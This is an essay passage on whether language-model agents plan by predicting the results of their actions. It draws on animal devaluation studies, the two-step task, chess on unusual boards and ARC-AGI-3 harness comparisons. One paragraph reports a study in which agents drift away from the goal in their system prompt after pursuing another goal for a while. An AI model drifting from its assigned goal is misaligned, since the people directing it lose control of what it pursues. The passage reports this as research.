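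In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what an agent would observe after a given action in ALFWorld, a text version of household chores. They rewarded one copy for matching the true result and a second for matching a result from a different moment, so the second copy's predictions got worse as it learned. They rewarded a third at random. The table gives results for tasks in which the prompt listed the possible actions.

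| Training | Predictions right | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True results | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Results from other moments | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy that learned false predictions did almost as well as the copy that learned true ones, and even random rewards nearly tripled the success rate for single attempts. Much of the improvement had little to do with planning. The untrained model failed to carry out an action in 63% of its steps and repeated itself in a quarter of them. All three trained copies failed to carry out an action in at most 20% of steps and repeated themselves in at most 4%. When the prompt didn't list the possible actions, the copy with the best predictions solved 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, while the other two solved 14.5% and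 14.3%.

True results did have some value, because the copy with true results was the most successful on single attempts when the prompt listed the actions. The VAGEN study also found some benefit from rewarding accurate predictions, but it didn't include a copy rewarded for false ones.

In one trace from the copy with false predictions, the agent is standing in front of an open microwave with an apple to heat. It writes that the microwave won't work, because there is no apple inside, and considers the stove. Then it decides to try the microwave anyway, and the apple heats up. The agent took the right action only because it didn't follow its false prediction.

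Che and colleagues also compared the copies at 710 fixed points in the tasks. The probability of the real outcome relative to a false one was roughly 10,000 times higher for the copy with true predictions than for the copy with false predictions. Yet the two copies chose similar actions after writing out their reasoning.

That is hard to reconcile with agents that choose actions by predicting their results, but the agents weren't trained to do so. Each copy learned to predict the result of an action that someone had already chosen, and never practised comparing the predicted results of several actions. An agent trained this way could learn a lot about what microwaves do and still not use that knowledge when deciding what to do with an apple.

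## Do choices still fit when the rules or the goals change?

Che and colleagues' agent predicted that the microwave wouldn't work, then used it anyway and heated its apple. The false prediction did no harm because microwaves heat food in nearly every kitchen, so the habit of using one was enough. If an experimenter changed the house so that the microwave cooled food and the fridge heated it, the habit would fail and the agent would need a correct prediction.

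A habit and a plan often lead to the same action as long as nothing changes. An agent that chooses by foresight works out the results of its actions again when it learns of a new rule or goal, so its choice should change right away. A learned pattern should change more slowly, because correcting it takes new successes and failures.

### Food that rats no longer want

The classic test of this kind is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used on rats in 1981. The rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and got another kind free. Then, with the lever removed, Adams and Dickinson made some rats ill after they ate the lever pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the lever was returned, the rats that had developed an aversion to the lever pellets pressed it less than the others.

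No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, and the lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned from pressing that it now led to something bad. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is now bad. In some later experiments, rats with much longer training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Rats can apparently plan at first and then act from habit once they have trained for long enough.

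A language model can pick up something like a habit within one conversation, because its earlier actions stay in its input. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in AI agents, had agents work towards a different goal for a while, after which they were supposed to return to the one in their system prompt. The longer they had worked towards the different goal, the further their stated goals at the end were from the assigned one. Most of the stated goals that had drifted mixed the two, and the stated goals generally matched what the agents did.

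This looks like the lag of a well-practised rat, but it could also come from an agent that has lost track of its goal and is planning sensibly for the wrong one. Experimenters testing foresight should therefore state the new goal just before the choice and check that the model can repeat it. *Technical Report* also included GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning training.

### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed the two-step task to separate habit from planning in people. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, describes a version in which players collect treasure. In each round, the player chooses action A or B. Action A leads to the first of two places 70% of the time and to the second 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In either place, the player picks one of two options and may find treasure.

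The most informative rounds are those in which the player chooses A, ends up in the second place, where A leads less often, and finds treasure there. A habit strengthens whatever came before a reward, so it favours A. A planner favours B, because the second place now looks better and B reaches it more often. Suppose both places seemed worth 0.5 and the treasure raises the second to 0.6. Then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

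| After choosing A | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place, treasure | A | A |
| Usual place, nothing | B | B |
| Unusual place, treasure | A | B |
| Unusual place, nothing | B | A |

People both plan and act from habit, according to *CogBench*. Researchers describe this mixture with a hybrid model, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses one as a baseline. In the simplest version, an action's value is w times its planned value plus (1 − w) times its habitual value. The weight w plays a similar role to g in Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row analysis, where g set the weight given to deeper moves.

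*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) ran the task for 20 rounds at a time on GPT-3, a language model that predates reasoning models. GPT-3's choices fitted the planning column, and the study concludes that the model relies on a deliberate, model-based approach. That is surprising for a model that was not trained to write out its reasoning, and there are two reasons to be careful with the result.

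The first reason comes from *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which trained a neural network on a version of the two-step task with a reinforcement learning method that only strengthens rewarded behaviour and contains no planning. The trained network still produced the pattern that neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning. It may have learned a rule for responding to each kind of round, or it may have learned to do something that deserves to be called planning, and we can't tell which from its choices alone. The other reason is that psychologists use the task widely, so a language model has probably read about it, including which answers count as clever.

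Nobody seems to have published a two-step or devaluation experiment on a reasoning model. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) cites evidence that disrupting the prefrontal cortex makes people's choices in the two-step task less model-based. During such an experiment on a reasoning model, an experimenter could similarly cut off or scramble the written deliberation and see whether the model's choices shift from planning towards habit.

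### Gold and silver

A simpler design, without chance or a long series of rounds, offers the model two routes. Route A leads to gold and route B to silver, and the user wants gold, so the model should choose A. If the experimenter only swaps where the routes lead, or the user only changes the goal to silver, the model should choose B. If both change, it should choose A, which now leads to the silver the user wants.

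| Routes | User wants | Right choice | Never adapts | Switches after any change | Always goes for gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gold | A | A | A | A |
| Swapped | Gold | B | A | B | B |
| Original | Silver | B | A | B | A |
| Swapped | Silver | A | A | B | B |
| Score | | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A model that simply switches its choice whenever something has changed fails only the last case, where both changes occur together. Its average accuracy would still be a respectable 75%, and it would be 100% if the experimenter left that case out.

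No model can pass by letting each change push it a fixed distance towards B. Let r be 1 if the routes are swapped and 0 otherwise, let g be 1 if the user wants silver and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model chooses B whenever

c + mr + ng > 0

The model gets the first case right only if c is below 0, and the next two only if c + m and c + n are both above 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2c + m + n > 0, so c + m + n > −c, which is positive. The model would then wrongly choose B in the last case. To get all four cases right, it has to combine the two facts, as the rats did.

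A model can still get all four cases right without considering where any route leads, if it switches once for each change, going to B and then back to A. Adding a third route prevents this. For example, A could at first lead to gold, B to silver and C to copper. The model is then told that A now leads to silver, B to copper and C to gold, and that the user wants copper. The answer is B, and counting changes doesn't produce it. It also helps to announce a few changes that shouldn't matter, such as new paint on the signposts, since a planner would stay with its choice.

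The experimenter could start with fifty rounds in which A is right, to give a habit a chance to form, then announce the change once and record only the next choice, without feedback. The experimenter should also vary the labels and the order of the routes between runs, because a model may prefer the option it read last.

Even a perfect score would not show whether the model used its written reasoning, because a network can probably match three routes to three metals without writing anything. Longer routes would make that harder. If A leads to the mill, the mill to the bridge and the bridge to the silver, writing the steps down is more likely to help, and an experimenter can check whether the model does worse with its reasoning switched off.

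If the model has written that B leads to silver, the experimenter can then change "silver" to "gold", delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model uses both the meaning of its prediction and the value of the outcome, the edit should make it more likely to choose B when the user wants gold and less likely when the user wants silver. If the edit made B more likely in both cases, the model would be responding to the edit's wording. The model is also less likely to correct the edit when the route is longer.

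### When the premises contradict the facts

Published tests on reasoning models change the rules in cruder ways. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, with instructions to reason only from those premises. Some of the arguments agreed with ordinary facts and others contradicted them, for example by treating cats as a kind of Siamese. Two of the models had reasoning training, either directly (o3-mini) or through distillation from DeepSeek-R1 (a version of Llama).

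The models were right 72% of the time when the argument agreed with the facts and 58% when it didn't. Extra steps barely widened this gap, but it was much wider for arguments with a "not" in them. It was about 32 percentage points for one common form, in which the premises say that one of two things is true and that the first is false, so the second must be true.

Knowledge from training influences the answer here, much as a habit formed under an old rule would. But the 14-point average may overstate how badly models reason, because the comparison covers only valid arguments. A model that tends to reject anything that sounds false will do badly on valid arguments with absurd conclusions, but the same tendency would help it with invalid ones.

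Joishy and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to ask the model whether the statement was believable before asking it to reason. This cut the gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4. The benefit disappeared when they put both requests into a single prompt. So writing down a judgement first, in a separate step, helped the model follow the unfamiliar premises. Judging an argument differs from choosing an action, but a model that can't set aside what it knows about cats will have trouble predicting what happens in a game where cats behave differently.

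### Long solutions and invalid moves

In 2025 there was a public dispute over whether reasoning models fail at puzzles because they can't reason or because they run out of output space. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had models solve puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Even when the prompt contained the correct procedure, the models failed at about the same size.

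Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, replied that the collapse was partly due to the length of the solutions. A solution with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 13 disks take 8,191. At about 8 tokens a move, the answer alone exceeds a limit of 64,000 tokens. Errors also accumulate, so a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time completes all 8,191 correctly only 44% of the time.

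The objection is sound for the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain everything. By Khan and colleagues' own summary, the models wrote less as they approached the point of collapse, while they were still well below their limits. Neither side's evidence is much use here, because the rules of the Tower of Hanoi are familiar and don't change. The experiment mainly measured whether models can carry out a very long procedure.

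The 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small grid, isn't affected by output limits in the same way. In a late 2025 test, four language models working without code or other tools often tried invalid moves. When a checker then gave them only valid moves to choose from, none of them solved any puzzles. They looped or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal. So even with the valid moves listed, these models were poor at judging which ones would help.

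### Chess boards that no game would produce

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) kept the rules fixed and varied how familiar the positions were, using 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second kind, each side made ten random legal moves from the start, which gives an odd position that still looks like chess. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces a side at random on the board.

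Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, according to the chess engine Stockfish. They capped the loss for one move at 1,000 and counted an illegal move as 1,000. GPT-5 played every position twice, once with minimal reasoning and once with moderate. The table gives rounded averages, some calculated from the percentages they report.

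| Positions | Loss with minimal reasoning | Loss with moderate reasoning | Reduction | Tokens with moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,426 |
| Random moves | 493 | 72 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Random pieces | 846 | 299 | 65% | 16,953 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 did better than random legal moves only in the familiar positions. On the scattered boards, all the GPT models without substantial reasoning made illegal moves at least 70% of the time. Newer models from other companies also struggled on these boards at their lowest reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of illegal moves rose from 2.2% in the familiar positions to 72.0% in the scattered ones, and a Gemini 3 model's rose from 0.2% to 51.6%.

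Pleiss and colleagues rightly consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. A bishop moves the same way on any board, so a player who had learned the rule wouldn't break it more often when the pieces stand in unusual places. The figures for the quality of legal moves are harder to interpret, because random boards may be more difficult to play. Even Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing itself, lost about 14 times as much in its worst category as in its best.

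They suggest that chains of thought work mainly by improving recall, because the benefit per token was smallest on the scattered boards. A thousand tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions and by 3.8% in scattered ones. But this measure is bound to favour the easy positions. The loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even a model that played every scattered board perfectly would reduce its loss by only about 5.9% per thousand tokens if it used 17,000 of them.

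In the table, however, moderate reasoning reduced the loss by about 547 points on the scattered boards and 40 in familiar positions. Written reasoning therefore helped most, in absolute terms, where GPT-5 had the least to recall, as expected from the two-door example.

Much of the improvement probably came from avoiding illegal moves, which requires keeping track of where the pieces stand but not comparing what each move leads to, so it doesn't mean GPT-5 looked ahead. OpenAI doesn't show GPT-5's raw reasoning, and Pleiss and colleagues leave the analysis of reasoning traces to future work. GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, was the only model that played with more than the lowest level of reasoning.

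### Games that come without rules

The strongest models have improved very quickly on a harder kind of test, in which nobody states the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a set of small, unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. At each step, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. With no text or stated goal, the player must find out by acting what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Most of the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person who is new to the game.

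Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize, and The Decoder reported that models had by then solved six of the 25 public games. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

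Astra's better-known score of 99.9% comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is therefore Astra's 62.7%, though TNW's own launch coverage had compared 7.8% with 99.9%.

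The score gap between the harnesses seems at first to test written reasoning, because the weights are the same and only what the model can read back has changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this argument for Sol, using OpenAI's own harness. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions make comparisons between companies fair.

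ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the results complicate OpenAI's explanation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If "none" means that Astra writes no hidden reasoning, the Provider Adapter had no hidden reasoning to keep, yet it still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the gain may then come from keeping a fuller record of earlier play. More reasoning made almost no difference with that record but generally helped without it, although "low" did worse than "none". The "none" setting was also the most expensive in both harnesses, which suggests that Astra took more turns or wrote more elsewhere, so the setting doesn't establish that Astra played without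 writing.

Astra's choices clearly fit rules that it had to discover, and its efficiency is further evidence of this. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. An agent that finds solutions by trying everything in the game can't do that, so Astra must rule out many options before it acts.

This doesn't show that the model uses its written predictions to choose between actions. The network might compare actions in its hidden states. It might also recognise a type of puzzle, such as a maze with guards, and apply what usually works there. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have closed goals, which makes both methods easier than they would be in the outside world.

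A model can succeed even when its prediction is false. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* describes a game in which Claude Opus finished the first level in 37 steps while wrongly assuming that a click teleports the character. It then failed the second level, which required it to match shapes precisely. Anyone judging by the first level alone would have thought the assumption correct. Each new level changes the conditions slightly, so it can expose a false theory that was good enough before.

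Some harnesses make the model use its predictions to choose moves. Zeng and colleagues' system has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the same model in the official test. These are the team's own figures, which ARC Prize hasn't verified, and the team reran weak games at a higher setting and kept the better score. Astra did something similar when it had a place to run code. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting and predicting patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what it saw. Because the forecast determines the move by design, as with the planners in the previous section, these scores are weak evidence of what a model does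 with predictions in ordinary text.

The notes that Astra, a frontier model, keeps for its own use in the Standard harness are more promising. They are dense, almost like algebra. One entry lists the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists a series of actions and the length each should produce, which are predictions that can be checked.

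Astra's reasoning is hidden, but its notes are visible, and the harness passes them back to the model as input. Because ARC Prize has published its testing code, an outside researcher could change one rule in the notes halfway through a game, for example by reversing which control extends a part and which retracts it, and watch the next few moves. If Astra pressed the wrong control, its choice would depend on the written rule. Pressing the right one would mean that it had worked out the rule again from the screen or had not been using the note. For comparison, the researcher could make a harmless edit, such as a new abbreviation for the same control. This is one of the few ways outsiders can intervene on written planning in a closed model.
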